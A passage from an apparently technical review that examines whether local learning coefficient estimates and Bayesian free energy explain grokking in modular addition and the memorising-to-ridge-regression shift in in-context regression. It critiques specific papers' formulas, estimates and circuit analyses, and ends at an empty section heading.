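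In their main experiment, Cullen and colleagues used *p* = 53, 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 random seeds. The training set in the baseline set-up holds 40 per cent of the 2,809 pairs. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The estimated LLC rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy climbed sharply. It kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, then reached a plateau. The curves were similar with other primes, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. The estimator uses only the training pairs, so the fall doesn't depend on access to the held-out answers.

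In Panickssery and Vaintrob's earlier runs, the estimate rose more steeply at about the time the networks began to generalise. A reader suggested that falling training loss could explain this. While a network is still improving, some nearby weights have lower loss than the current ones, which lowers the estimate. The estimate can therefore rise as training approaches a minimum, even if the kind of solution stays the same. This could also explain some of the rise before the peak in Cullen and colleagues' runs, but it is a poor explanation for the later fall, because a further drop in training loss would tend to raise the estimate.

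Shrinking weights are a more plausible alternative. Weight decay can make the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights, and the sampler's pull towards its starting point then hides more of the remaining sensitivity. At Cullen and colleagues' settings, a direction contributes only half its full value to the estimate when its curvature is 1/6, and less at lower curvature. The estimate could therefore fall while the true LLC stayed the same.

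Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the total curvature of the loss. It peaked and fell along with the LLC estimate during grokking, but after the network had generalised, it rose while the estimate continued to fall. A concentration of curvature in fewer directions can explain this later fall. At their settings, a total curvature of 100 adds about 188 to the estimate if 1,000 directions share it equally, but only about 43 if 100 directions do.

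They also report that higher learning rates gave lower LLC peaks and less severe grokking, though they call the link with singular learning theory "an interpretive connection". Their measure of severity averages the gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, but it is zero for runs that never reach 95 per cent validation accuracy. Lower average severity could therefore mean faster generalisation or more runs that failed to generalise. Such failures are a real possibility, since the highest learning rate in Tian's small-data example led to a solution that didn't generalise.

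Lakkapragada tested whether changes in free energy predict how long grokking takes. This experiment also used *p* = 53 and 40 per cent of the table, with 500 networks, of which 168 grokked. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the transition and used it to calculate the free energy. The hypothesis, which borrows from a law of chemical reaction rates, was

$$\text{time to grok} \propto \exp\left(\beta_{\text{eff}}\,(F_{\text{before}}-F_{\text{after}})\right),$$

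where $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is a constant that depends on the training settings. The data showed a weak relationship, with a downward slope when plotted against the logarithm of the time. Lakkapragada calls this consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula as written predicts an upward slope if $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is positive. A repeat on a toy model with several transitions was inconclusive, and the direction of its slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

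The analogy also has a problem, because reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states, whereas this formula uses only the difference between the states. Two networks could gain the same amount of evidence by generalising and still take very different times to do so. The weak fit is therefore a poor test of whether evidence favours the general rule. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

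### Checking the formulas

Cullen and colleagues also calculated what the LLC should be before and after grokking. Their method counts the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the network's outputs, and halves that number. For the memorising stage, they assume that the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns. This gives

$$\tfrac12 p(2p-1) \le \lambda_{\text{mem}} \le \tfrac12 pK.$$

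For a generic generalising solution, in which all the weights can change, their figure of $(3p-1)/2$ per neuron gives $\lambda_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac12 K(3p-1)$.

The table gives the values for the main experiment, with *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024.

| Solution | LLC |
|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic formula | 80,896 |

At face value, the generalising solution's complexity is about three times the upper bound for memorising. The LLC term would then favour memorising, and the LLC estimate should have risen during grokking, but it fell.

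Cullen and colleagues call the third figure a reference value and say that a trained network's LLC may be lower. If the solution effectively uses only $K_{\text{eff}}$ distinct neurons, the formula gives $79K_{\text{eff}}$. When $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 35 or less, the generalising solution must have a lower LLC than the memorising one, because 79 × 35 = 2,765 is below the lower bound for memorising. When $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 344 or more, the generalising solution cannot have the lower LLC. Between those values, the bounds don't determine which solution has the lower LLC.

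Cullen and colleagues' theorem gives $\lambda_{\text{mem}} = \tfrac12 p\min(l,K)$ for the memorising solution, where *l* is the number of dimensions that the squared sums can span. Combinations of these squared sums can pick out any single pair of inputs, so *l* is $p^2$, or 2,809. This is larger than *K*, the 1,024 neurons, so $\lambda_{\text{mem}}$ equals its upper bound of 27,136. By these formulas, the generalising solution has the lower LLC if it effectively uses 343 neurons or fewer, about a third of the total. The cut-off remains about a third at other widths up to $p^2$, because $\lambda_{\text{mem}}$ also grows with the width.

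Known constructions are well below this cut-off. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024) builds an exact solution from six neurons for each of 26 frequencies, or 156 neurons in total. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a solution with at most 4*p*, or 212, neurons. At 79 per neuron, the first has an LLC of 12,324 and the second at most 16,748. By contrast, the memorising construction in *Composing Global Solutions* uses one neuron for each of the 2,809 pairs.

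Training need not find such economical solutions. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem about networks with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons that maximise the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong one. Every neuron in such a network uses a single frequency, and together the neurons use all the frequencies. The theorem determines the kind of solution but not how many neurons it uses. Cullen and colleagues find that their LLC estimates rise in proportion to the number of neurons, and infer that a wide network isn't just a small solution with idle neurons added. This is evidence against a fixed 156 or 212 effective neurons, but the effective neurons could still be a constant fraction of the total, below a third.

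The comparison also counts different sets of weights for the two solutions. The proof in Cullen and colleagues' appendix confirms that the memorising formula counts only changes to the second layer, which gives *p* directions per neuron. Allowing the first layer to change could add up to 2*p* − 1 more, for a total of 3*p* − 1, the same as in the generalising formula. This difference in counting could therefore explain the entire threefold gap.

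The same proof uses the loss averaged over all $p^2$ pairs. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a network that has memorised only its training pairs gets most of the others wrong, so it isn't at a minimum of this average. Averaging over the training pairs alone would avoid this problem and still give 27,136. But with about 1,120 training pairs and only 1,024 fixed features, the second layer generally can't fit all the targets exactly. It might still rank the correct answer first for every training pair, but it would not be the zero-loss solution that the theory assumes.

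The generalising value of 80,896 is too high for this task under the paper's own counting method. With 2,809 possible inputs and 53 outputs, the network produces only 148,877 numbers. After subtracting averages, half of that gives a ceiling of about 74,400. The formula exceeds this ceiling because it also counts changes to the function that don't affect the output for any pair of symbols. The estimator uses only the training pairs, for which the ceiling is just under 30,000. With all weights free, one would expect generic memorising and generalising solutions both to reach it. Any difference between them would have to come from the special structure of the trained weights, such as many neurons sharing a frequency, which the generic formula leaves out.

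Cullen and colleagues warn in their appendices against comparing estimates directly with the formulas, but they don't resolve the problems above. When they changed only the sampler's pull and step size on one trained model, the LLC estimate varied by orders of magnitude. The fall in the LLC during grokking is therefore better supported than their theoretical explanation for it.

Lakkapragada also found that, on a regression task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower estimated LLC than a generalising linear model built from sines and cosines. This shows that memorising doesn't always mean a higher LLC, but the two models had different designs, so it isn't a comparison of solutions inside one network.

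Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, get the expected ranking from a simplified model with one weight for each pair of frequencies. Memorising uses all $p^2$ weights, while addition uses only $p$. The LLC proxy is half the number of active weights, which gives $p^2/2$ for memorising and $p/2$ for addition, or about 4,705 and 49 when $p = 97$. However, the training objective explicitly penalises active weights, so the preference for the simpler solution is built in. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the model as a source of hypotheses about ordinary networks.

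Their explanation of the switch also has the direction reversed. They compare free energies of roughly

$$F_{\text{mem}} = bp^2\log n,\qquad F_{\text{gen}} = n\epsilon + bp\log n,$$

where *b* sets the strength of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small remaining error in the generalising solution. They say that memorising wins at first and generalising wins as *n* grows. But with a fixed error, the leading terms can only switch the preference from the simpler solution to the more accurate one, which here means from generalising to memorising. To get the switch they describe, the error would have to disappear during training, and the growing sample size would not be what causes it.

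### Memorising changes with every example

The free energy formula describes a fixed solution as the number of examples grows. A network that computes addition can keep the same weights when a new pair is added to its training set, but one that has memorised the set usually has to change them. Modulo 97, if the memorising network's probability for the right answer to an unseen pair averages 1/97, keeping the old weights lowers the log-likelihood by at least about 4.6 nats per new pair on average. The weights that memorise 4,704 answers therefore usually differ from those that memorise 4,705.

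Letting the sample grow without limit does not solve this either. Addition modulo 53 has only 2,809 input pairs, and random sampling with replacement would take about 24,000 draws on average to produce them all. A network that had memorised the answer to every pair would make no mistakes. The difference between memorised and general answers only shows up on smaller samples, where a large-sample formula is least reliable.

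Cullen and colleagues' experiment is far from the large-sample limit. Their formula gives the 156-neuron solution an LLC of 12,324, so with 1,120 examples its complexity penalty would be about 86,500 nats. If we treat the squared error as a negative log probability with a noise variance of one, a network that always outputs zero loses only about 550 nats on the whole training set. The two leading terms, taken literally, would therefore favour a network that has learned nothing. The neglected terms must be huge, so multiplying an LLC difference by $\log n$ can't give reliable posterior odds here.

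A simpler calculation shows why evidence might nevertheless favour the rule. Instead of a network, imagine a learner that gives every possible table of answers modulo 97 the same prior probability, $97^{-9409}$. After it has seen *n* different pairs, $97^{9409-n}$ tables still fit. Their combined evidence is $97^{-n}$, so the free energy of memorising is

$$F_{\text{mem}} = n\log 97 \approx 4.6n.$$

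We can add the addition rule as a separate hypothesis with a negative log prior probability of 5,000 nats. The rule fits every pair, so its free energy stays at 5,000 nats as examples are added. Memorising has higher evidence until about 1,090 examples, after which the rule does.

In this calculation, the penalty for memorising grows in proportion to *n*, not $\log n$. Real networks don't give every table the same prior probability, but Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates for random tables also grew roughly in proportion to the number of training answers. If the penalty for memorising an addition table is about the same as for a random one, the evidence should favour a general rule once there are enough examples. This argument does not require assigning a fixed LLC to memorising.

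The calculation also sums the evidence from many tables. After 4,704 examples, their combined free energy is about 21,500 nats, while that of any single complete table is about 43,000. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found similar variation among trained networks. Networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still made substantially different predictions on unseen images, depending on their starting weights. An LLC estimate around one memorising network doesn't include the evidence from all the others.

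Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, make a related argument about weight size. They call a circuit, the part of a network that carries out one computation, more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. On average, memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general circuit can stay as efficient as before. So there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Well above this size, weight decay favours the general circuit, so the network should grok. It should not grok well below it, where memorising is more efficient. This fits the sharp dependence on data that Power and colleagues found, although they measured the time to generalise rather than a threshold.

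Gu and colleagues prove a stronger result for large tables. Their theorem covers all ReLU networks of a given design that have the smallest possible weight norm while still answering every training pair correctly by a fixed margin. If the training set is a fixed fraction of an addition table, even the worst of these networks gets nearly all the held-out pairs right as the table grows. The same holds for every finite abelian group, a family of operations that includes modular addition. The networks they trained may not have the smallest possible norm, so the theorem doesn't explain those runs directly.

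Under a Gaussian prior, which favours small weights, the most probable weights among those that meet the margins therefore compute the general rule. Evidence also depends on the volume around those weights, which the theorem doesn't measure. Still, the theorem suggests that the prior term, which an LLC comparison leaves out, could favour general rules on modular addition even where the LLC formulas are inconclusive.

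## When memorising fits the data better: tests on in-context regression

A lookup table and the rule for addition can fit the same training sums equally well. Researchers have also studied a task on which a memorising solution fits the training data better than the general one, however much data there is. On this task, the free energy formula predicts the opposite switch to grokking. The general solution may have the higher evidence at first, but the memorising solution should eventually overtake it as the data grows.

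### The task and two ways to solve it

Raventós, Paul and colleagues introduced this version of the task in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Before training, they drew *M* rules at random, each a list *t* of eight numbers from a normal distribution. To make a training sequence, they picked one of the *M* rules and 16 random inputs *x*, also lists of eight numbers, and calculated each output as $y = t^\top x$ plus noise. A transformer had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. Every sequence was new, so memorising sequences would not help, but all the sequences used the same *M* rules.

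One way to predict the outputs is ridge regression, which makes no use of the stored rules. If the rows of *X* are the inputs so far, *Y* is the list of their outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, it estimates the rule as

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

This is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. The memorising method instead averages the *M* stored rules, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs so far:

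$$\hat t_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\,t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_m = \sum_j (y_j - t_m^\top x_j)^2.$$

Both methods then predict $\hat t^\top x$ for the next input. Each prediction is a Bayesian posterior average, and the methods differ only in their prior over rules. Ridge regression allows any rule from the normal distribution, while the memorising predictor allows only the *M* rules used in training.

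Suppose each rule is a single number, the two stored rules are 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the first pair is *x* = 1, *y* = 0.6. The memorising predictor estimates the rule as 0.98 and ridge regression estimates it as 0.48. If the true rule is 1, the memorising predictor is much closer. But if the true rule is 0.5, which is not stored, and ten pairs with *x* = 1 have an average output of 0.5, ridge regression estimates 0.49 and the memorising predictor estimates almost exactly 1.

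We can roughly estimate memorising's advantage on the full task. With a noise variance of 0.125, the first pair gives about 2.1 nats of information about the rule, and the next few give slightly less. Identifying one rule out of 128 takes log 128, or 4.9 nats, so the memorising predictor usually needs only two or three pairs. Ridge regression needs at least eight, because it has eight unknown numbers to determine. If both methods give full probability distributions, not knowing the rule raises ridge regression's log loss by about 18 nats over a sequence of 16 pairs, and raises memorising's by at most log *M* for *M* rules. Memorising therefore leads by at least 13 nats per sequence with 128 rules, and by more than 7 with 32,768.

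Memorising also does better on held-out sequences made from the same *M* rules. Neither an ordinary validation test nor the conditional score that Lotfi and colleagues recommend would therefore select ridge regression here, because it does better only on new rules.

Raventós and colleagues found that transformers nevertheless learned something close to ridge regression when *M* was large. With up to about 64 rules, their eight-layer networks matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new rules. With more rules, the networks moved towards ridge regression, even though matching the memorising predictor would have given a lower training loss. Training on more sequences brought the networks closer to the memorising predictor below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules, and closer to ridge regression above it. Stronger weight decay lowered this threshold, while more layers or wider embeddings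 raised it.

They call this behaviour non-Bayesian because the networks did not adopt the best predictor for the rules they had been trained on. The label refers to inferring the rule within one sequence, whereas model evidence concerns inferring the network's weights from whole training sequences. A learner that is Bayesian about its weights could keep using ridge regression for a long time if the weights that store thousands of rules occupy a very small part of weight space.

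### Passing through ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues used the task to test this idea by training two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on 23 values of *M* from 1 to 32,768, and on an unlimited supply of rules. All the networks started from the same weights, and each trained for 150,000 steps on about 154 million sequences. The noise variance was 0.125. They tracked each network's progress by measuring its loss on new rules, which is low for ridge regression and high for memorising.

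| Stored rules *M* | Step with the lowest loss on new rules | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge regression |
| 32,768 | 150,000 | ridge regression |

Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended near the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression. For networks trained on 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. With 128 rules, the loss began to rise after about 15 million sequences. Networks trained on very few rules memorised them without first approaching ridge regression.

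Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern in an analysis of the outputs that used neither predictor. They looked for the main directions in which the outputs of all the networks varied over training. The second direction lined up with the difference between memorising and ridge regression, and the paths of the networks with intermediate *M* bent towards ridge regression before turning away. The first two directions together captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation, so they leave out much of the networks' development.

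They explain the detour by the crossover between a simple solution and a more accurate one. When *M* is small, memorising the rules is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so it has the higher evidence. As *M* grows, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in accuracy shrinks. Ridge regression then has the higher evidence until there is enough data to justify the extra complexity, and for large *M* training may end before then.

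This task suits the free energy formula better than modular addition, where each new sum usually forces a memorising network to change its weights. A network that has stored 128 rules can keep the same weights for each new sequence, because the sequence comes from a rule it has already stored. Its complexity stays fixed while its total accuracy advantage grows, so more sequences from these rules shift the evidence towards memorising. Adding rules has the opposite effect, because memorising becomes more complex and its accuracy advantage per sequence shrinks. The evidence therefore does not always favour algorithms that work on new tasks, and collecting more data does not necessarily help them.

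### What the LLC estimates add

The explanation holds only if the memorising solution has a higher LLC than ridge regression at intermediate *M*. Carroll and colleagues could not calculate the LLC from the two formulas, because it depends on how a network encodes a solution. They estimated it for the fully trained networks, using those with small *M* to represent memorising and those with large *M* to represent ridge regression. The estimates agreed with the prediction. For large *M*, they settled at a common value. For small *M*, they rose with the number of rules and passed that value at about the point where the detour through ridge regression began.

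Above *M* = 32, however, the estimated LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that these networks may only partly implement the memorising predictor. The plateau makes the timing hard to explain. Between 32 and 128 rules, the turning point moved from step 3,180 to step 14,700, more than four times as late. By the rough calculation above, memorising's lead over ridge regression falls by only about 10 per cent over that range, so if the difference in LLC stayed constant, the crossover should have come only slightly later. If the two LLCs were very close, a small rise that the estimates missed could account for the delay. Another possibility is that training steps may not have the same effect as independent examples.

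The sampler's settings are another reason for caution. Carroll and colleagues multiplied the average loss by 30, the weight it would have after only 30 sequences, but the networks moved away from ridge regression after millions. The estimates therefore compare the two solutions on a much coarser scale than a Bayesian learner would use to choose between them, and the earlier discussion of temperature showed that comparisons on different scales can disagree. Some of the sampling runs had also not settled for networks with few rules, which are the ones that represent memorising.

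Carroll and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They assume that the lower-order terms of the free energy cancel, which may be wrong, especially when *n* is small. They compare predictions mainly on sequences from the training rules, so the networks may differ from both predictors on other sequences. They are also unsure whether the weights at the end of a run represent the solutions that competed earlier. When they tracked the LLC estimate through training, it jumped near the turning point for some of the smaller intermediate values of *M*. For larger intermediate values, the jump was weak or absent, and a general fall in the estimates across all the networks may have hidden it.

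The loss measurements and the detour are therefore well established. The LLC estimates support the proposed explanation qualitatively, but they don't show that the formula predicts when a network will switch. The formula also doesn't explain why the networks above the threshold never left ridge regression.

### Scoring algorithms as descriptions of the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues studied the same change by fitting their formula for the odds of the two predictors to the network's outputs. Besides regression, they studied a task where the network estimates the proportions of coloured balls in a hidden urn, and another where it labels items using either the examples in its input or labels stored during training.

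Their model treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors:

$$\text{output} = p\times\text{memorising prediction} + (1-p)\times\text{general prediction}.$$

The weight *p* is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor, and its log-odds after *N* training steps are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}}) - \log 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right).$$

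Here $L_{\text{gen}}$ and $L_{\text{mem}}$ are the two predictors' average losses on training sequences, and $K_{\text{gen}}$ and $K_{\text{mem}}$ are the compressed sizes, in bits, of their code and data. Each $K$ is the smallest size that any of four standard compressors achieved. If the log-odds were −2, for example, the output would be about 12 per cent memorising and 88 per cent general.

The model has three constants: α controls how slowly extra training adds to the evidence, β how strongly size counts against a predictor, and γ the overall weight of the loss. Wurgaft and colleagues used a single set of constants for 11 training runs. They fitted it on 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and number of rules, and kept the other 20 per cent for testing.

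Across 72 grids of such combinations, with networks and tasks of different sizes, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the regression outputs. In the urn task, the rank correlation averaged 0.97, and in the labelling task, the predicted labels matched the network's 92 per cent of the time. The formula also predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of rules. This happened in the urn task, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorised more, which appeared in the fitted formula as a smaller penalty for complexity.

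This is good evidence that the networks' behaviour changes as if it depended on a balance between loss and complexity. The formula has only three constants, and dropping any of them made the fit worse. An earlier method fitted a separate weight at every point of the grid, which would have taken more than 900 numbers here.

Because of α, the formula does not test model evidence directly. The loss term grows in proportion to *n* in the free energy, but only as $N^{1-\alpha}$ in the fitted formula. If α were 0.5, a hundred times as much training would make the loss term only ten times as large. Without this slower growth, the formula predicted that memorising would take over much too early. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the slower growth as a sign that neural networks use their data inefficiently. If so, the network resembles an inefficient Bayesian learner, and its behaviour would not match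 the posterior that the local evidence describes.

The prior also depends partly on the fit, because the fitted parameter β converts compressed size into probability. In three settings of the labelling task, compressed size didn't explain why networks memorised when there were few items, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the general program by five. The measure counts a program's standard operations as adding no complexity, but some may be much harder for a transformer to carry out than others. The model also leaves out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well. As with the two wrong theories of a coin, a high probability for one of two candidates doesn't rule out a better third candidate.

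Even with only two candidates, the conclusion can depend on how one measures resemblance. In runs with 256 or 512 rules, the regression networks moved closer to both predictors as training went on, but they approached the memorising one faster. Such a network looks increasingly general if one measures only its distance from ridge regression, but it looks as though it is drifting towards memorising if one measures its position between the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues use this to dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression.

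### The same prediction from different beliefs

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point to a further weakness in comparing average predictions, which is that different posteriors can give the same average. Suppose a rule consists of two weights, and the only pair so far has the input (1, 1) and the output 1. With a normal prior, the posterior for both weights centres on 0.5. A different prior, under which each weight is probably close to zero, also gives both an average of 0.5, but most of the posterior probability is on one weight being near 1 and the other near 0. For the next input (1, −1), both posteriors predict 0 on average, but the most likely output is 0 under the first and near 1 or −1 under the second.

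Their remedy is to let the network continue a sequence by itself many times and work out the rule that each completed sequence implies. The spread of these rules approximates the network's posterior, and starting from an empty sequence gives its prior. They applied this method to regression, the urn task and sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. The networks still changed from memorising to general behaviour as the number of rules grew, and the temporary general phase still appeared, so the earlier comparisons had not been misleading on these tasks.

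The method still uses only the network's outputs, so it can show that a network behaves as if it had a particular set of rules, but not whether the weights contain such a set. Similarly, the weighted average in the fitted formula does not show whether the network runs both methods and combines their answers or carries out a single calculation whose results happen to lie between them. Wurgaft and colleagues say explicitly that they do not explain how a transformer's weights produce the average.

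### Two circuits or one calculation

Two papers from 2026 address that gap and reach different conclusions. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Cole Gibson, Wenping Cui and Gautam Reddy traced the circuits in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from *K* Markov chains, each with ten symbols. They removed one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

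The best general method used an induction head. One layer recorded which symbol came before each position, and the next layer found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged what followed them. The best memorising method summarised all the neighbouring pairs of symbols in a single vector that identified the chain, and a later layer used the vector to retrieve that chain's probabilities. When the researchers replaced one chain's vector with another's, the network's predictions followed the second chain. So memorising and generalising were separate mechanisms in these networks.

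However, the evidence for each mechanism did not by itself determine which one developed first. The general circuit appeared only when *K* was above about 94. Near this value, some networks formed it early, while otherwise similar networks with different random seeds did not form it during the run. The researchers then slowed the general circuit's learning by rescaling part of its gradient, which roughly doubled the number of chains the network needed to generalise. The rescaling did not change the data or the function that any given weights compute, so with the same prior, every region's local evidence stayed the same. The outcome must therefore also have depended on how fast the circuits could form.

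A second boundary, which the researchers estimate at about 7,000 chains, seems to reflect network capacity. Below it, networks that had learned the general method eventually began to memorise, but the time this took rose steeply as *K* approached the boundary. The researchers also found that the memorising type of circuit can itself implement the general method in some designs, so a good match to the general predictor would not show which circuit produced it.

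Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, returned to regression and found the temporary general phase in much simpler models. They studied kernel regression, which fits weights to a fixed set of features and can't build new circuits. The kernels they analysed learn polynomial terms of low degree first. On this task, a kernel first learns the average of the stored rules. Next come terms of degree three, chiefly

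$$\left(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\right)x_{\text{next}},$$

apart from a scaling factor and a correction for the average rule. The sum in brackets is a crude estimate of the current rule, and multiplying it by the next input gives a prediction that works for new rules as well as stored ones. Terms of higher degree then pull the estimate towards the stored rules.

Ridge regression is therefore approximately an early, truncated version of the memorising predictor. The higher terms depend on third- and higher-order statistics of the stored rules. These statistics are zero for a normal distribution, but a finite set of rules drawn from one has nonzero values by chance. These values shrink as the number of rules grows, which explains why a larger *M* delays memorising.

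Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, always with 256 rules. They gave the rules zero mean and equal variance in every direction, then changed their kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic related to the weight of a distribution's tails. Reducing the kurtosis to 30 per cent of its usual value delayed memorising, and removing it kept the network near ridge regression for the whole run. In a simpler network with fixed features, four carefully chosen rules were enough for almost perfect generalisation on three-number tasks, with no sign of memorising after a billion training sequences.

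These results are a problem for any measure of complexity that mainly counts stored rules. The transformers with reduced kurtosis and those with none had the same number of rules to store, and the two rule sets should compress to similar sizes, yet the transformers memorised at different times. The LLC might account for this, since the shape of the rule set could change how precisely the weights have to encode it, but nobody has measured the LLC in these networks.

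The kernel result also shows that the temporary phase does not by itself establish a competition between two solutions. Kernel regression adjusts only the weights on its features, so its squared-error loss has a single minimum, apart from flat directions. Ridge regression is a stage on the way to that minimum and has no separate minimum with its own LLC. Kernel regression can still be described in Bayesian terms, because with a penalty on large weights it gives the mean prediction of a Gaussian process. But the posterior shifts gradually as more data arrive, with no jump from one region to another.

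This account is less certain for transformers. With 16 pairs and eight-number rules, the degree-three terms recover only 16/25, or 64 per cent, of the rule's size on average, and the next general term raises this to about 85 per cent. The transformers came close to ridge regression, so they must calculate more than the degree-three terms. The kurtosis experiment supports the predicted order of learning, but a transformer could learn in that order and still build a separate memorising circuit.

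The Markov chain results don't show whether regression networks contain two separate solutions either. An induction head needs two layers to work together, which helps to explain why it forms suddenly, and regression may not require anything similar. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the temporary general phase in the urn task with a one-layer transformer, which never learned an induction head. Carroll and colleagues leave a circuit-level analysis of their regression networks to future work. Comparing the local evidence for each solution makes sense if those networks contain two separate ones. But if memorising develops by adding small corrections to ridge regression, there may be no natural boundary between the two regions, and the ratio of their evidences would depend on where one drew it.

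## Can different algorithms receive the same evidence?

Two solutions can occupy clearly separate regions of weight space and still have the same local evidence. Each setting of the weights affects the integral only through its prior density and the probabilities it gives to the training answers. One can therefore sort the weights in a region by their training loss and ignore everything else about them. Let $\ell_{\min}$ be the lowest training loss in a region *U*, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ now stand for the prior probability of the weights in *U* whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of it. Then

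$$Z_n(U) = e^{-n\ell_{\min}}\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,dV(\varepsilon).$$

If two regions have the same lowest loss and the same *V*, their evidences are equal, however differently their weights calculate the answers.

Exact ties are easy to construct. The imaginary learner in the section on modular addition gives every table of answers modulo 97 the same prior probability. After 4,704 examples, the addition table has the same evidence as any other table that fits them, although nearly all of those tables give wrong answers for most of the remaining pairs.

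Different network solutions can also have exactly the same evidence. If we multiply every number by 5 modulo 97, in both the inputs and the answers, a solution that uses the trigonometric score with *k* = 1 becomes one that uses *k* = 5. Sums stay correct because 5*a* + 5*b* = 5(*a* + *b*). The change only rearranges the weights attached to the different numbers, so a prior that treats those weights alike gives both solutions the same probability. If the training set is the whole table, the two solutions have the same evidence, and so do the solutions for all 48 distinct frequencies.

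Conversely, two solutions that compute the same function can have different evidence. Suppose a model predicts $uv^2x$ and the right answer is always zero, so setting either *u* or *v* to zero solves the task. Near *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, the loss rises as $u^2$, so the LLC is 1/2. Near *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, the loss rises as $v^4$, so the LLC is 1/4. With 10,000 examples, the second solution's complexity penalty is lower by 2.3 nats.

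### Four circuits or seven

Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks for modular addition usually learned several frequencies, each visible as a circle of numbers in the network's internal representation. For the largest prime they tried, different runs learned between four and seven circles, yet the LLC estimates were within about 10 per cent of each other. If each circle added the same amount to the LLC, seven circles would give an LLC 75 per cent higher than four.

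They suggest that the near-solutions form several surfaces that cross, one for each circle or small group of circles. In a simple example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, two lines of perfect solutions cross at the origin, and the LLC is 1/2 both there and everywhere else on the lines. They caution that networks with several circles have a lower loss than this picture predicts, and they expect the LLC to be independent of the number of circles only at moderate levels of weight decay.

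Similar LLCs don't guarantee similar evidence. At *p* = 23, where the LLC estimate was about 184 and the training set had about 423 answers, a 10 per cent difference in LLC would shift the log-odds by about 110 nats. The result does show that a network's LLC isn't enough to work out how many circuits it has.

### The clock and the pizza

A network with seven circles arguably runs the same algorithm as one with four, with more repetition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a larger difference between two kinds of transformer trained on addition modulo 59. Both place each number *a* on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/59$, but they combine the two inputs differently.

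The "clock" procedure multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the angle $\omega(a+b)$. It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, as in the trigonometric rule at the start. The "pizza" procedure takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The resulting score is

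$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With *k* = 1, it equals 1 when *a* = *b*, but only 0.027 when the inputs are 29 apart, which puts them almost opposite each other on the circle. The right answer then barely stands out, so a network needs other circles to compensate. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a clock network with three circles.

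In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in each circle's outputs and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Networks switched sharply between the two procedures as the researchers changed the networks' width or the strength of their attention heads. Many networks also ran several imperfect copies of the pizza procedure in parallel.

Because 59 is odd, the first factor is never zero, so the two formulas rank the same answer first for every pair. They give it different probabilities, so the evidence can distinguish them through the loss alone. If several circles and large weights bring both losses close to zero, the comparison depends on the volume around each solution, which Zhong and colleagues did not measure. Their clearest examples also come from networks with different kinds of attention, so these solutions are not two regions of one weight space.

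### One algorithm or two

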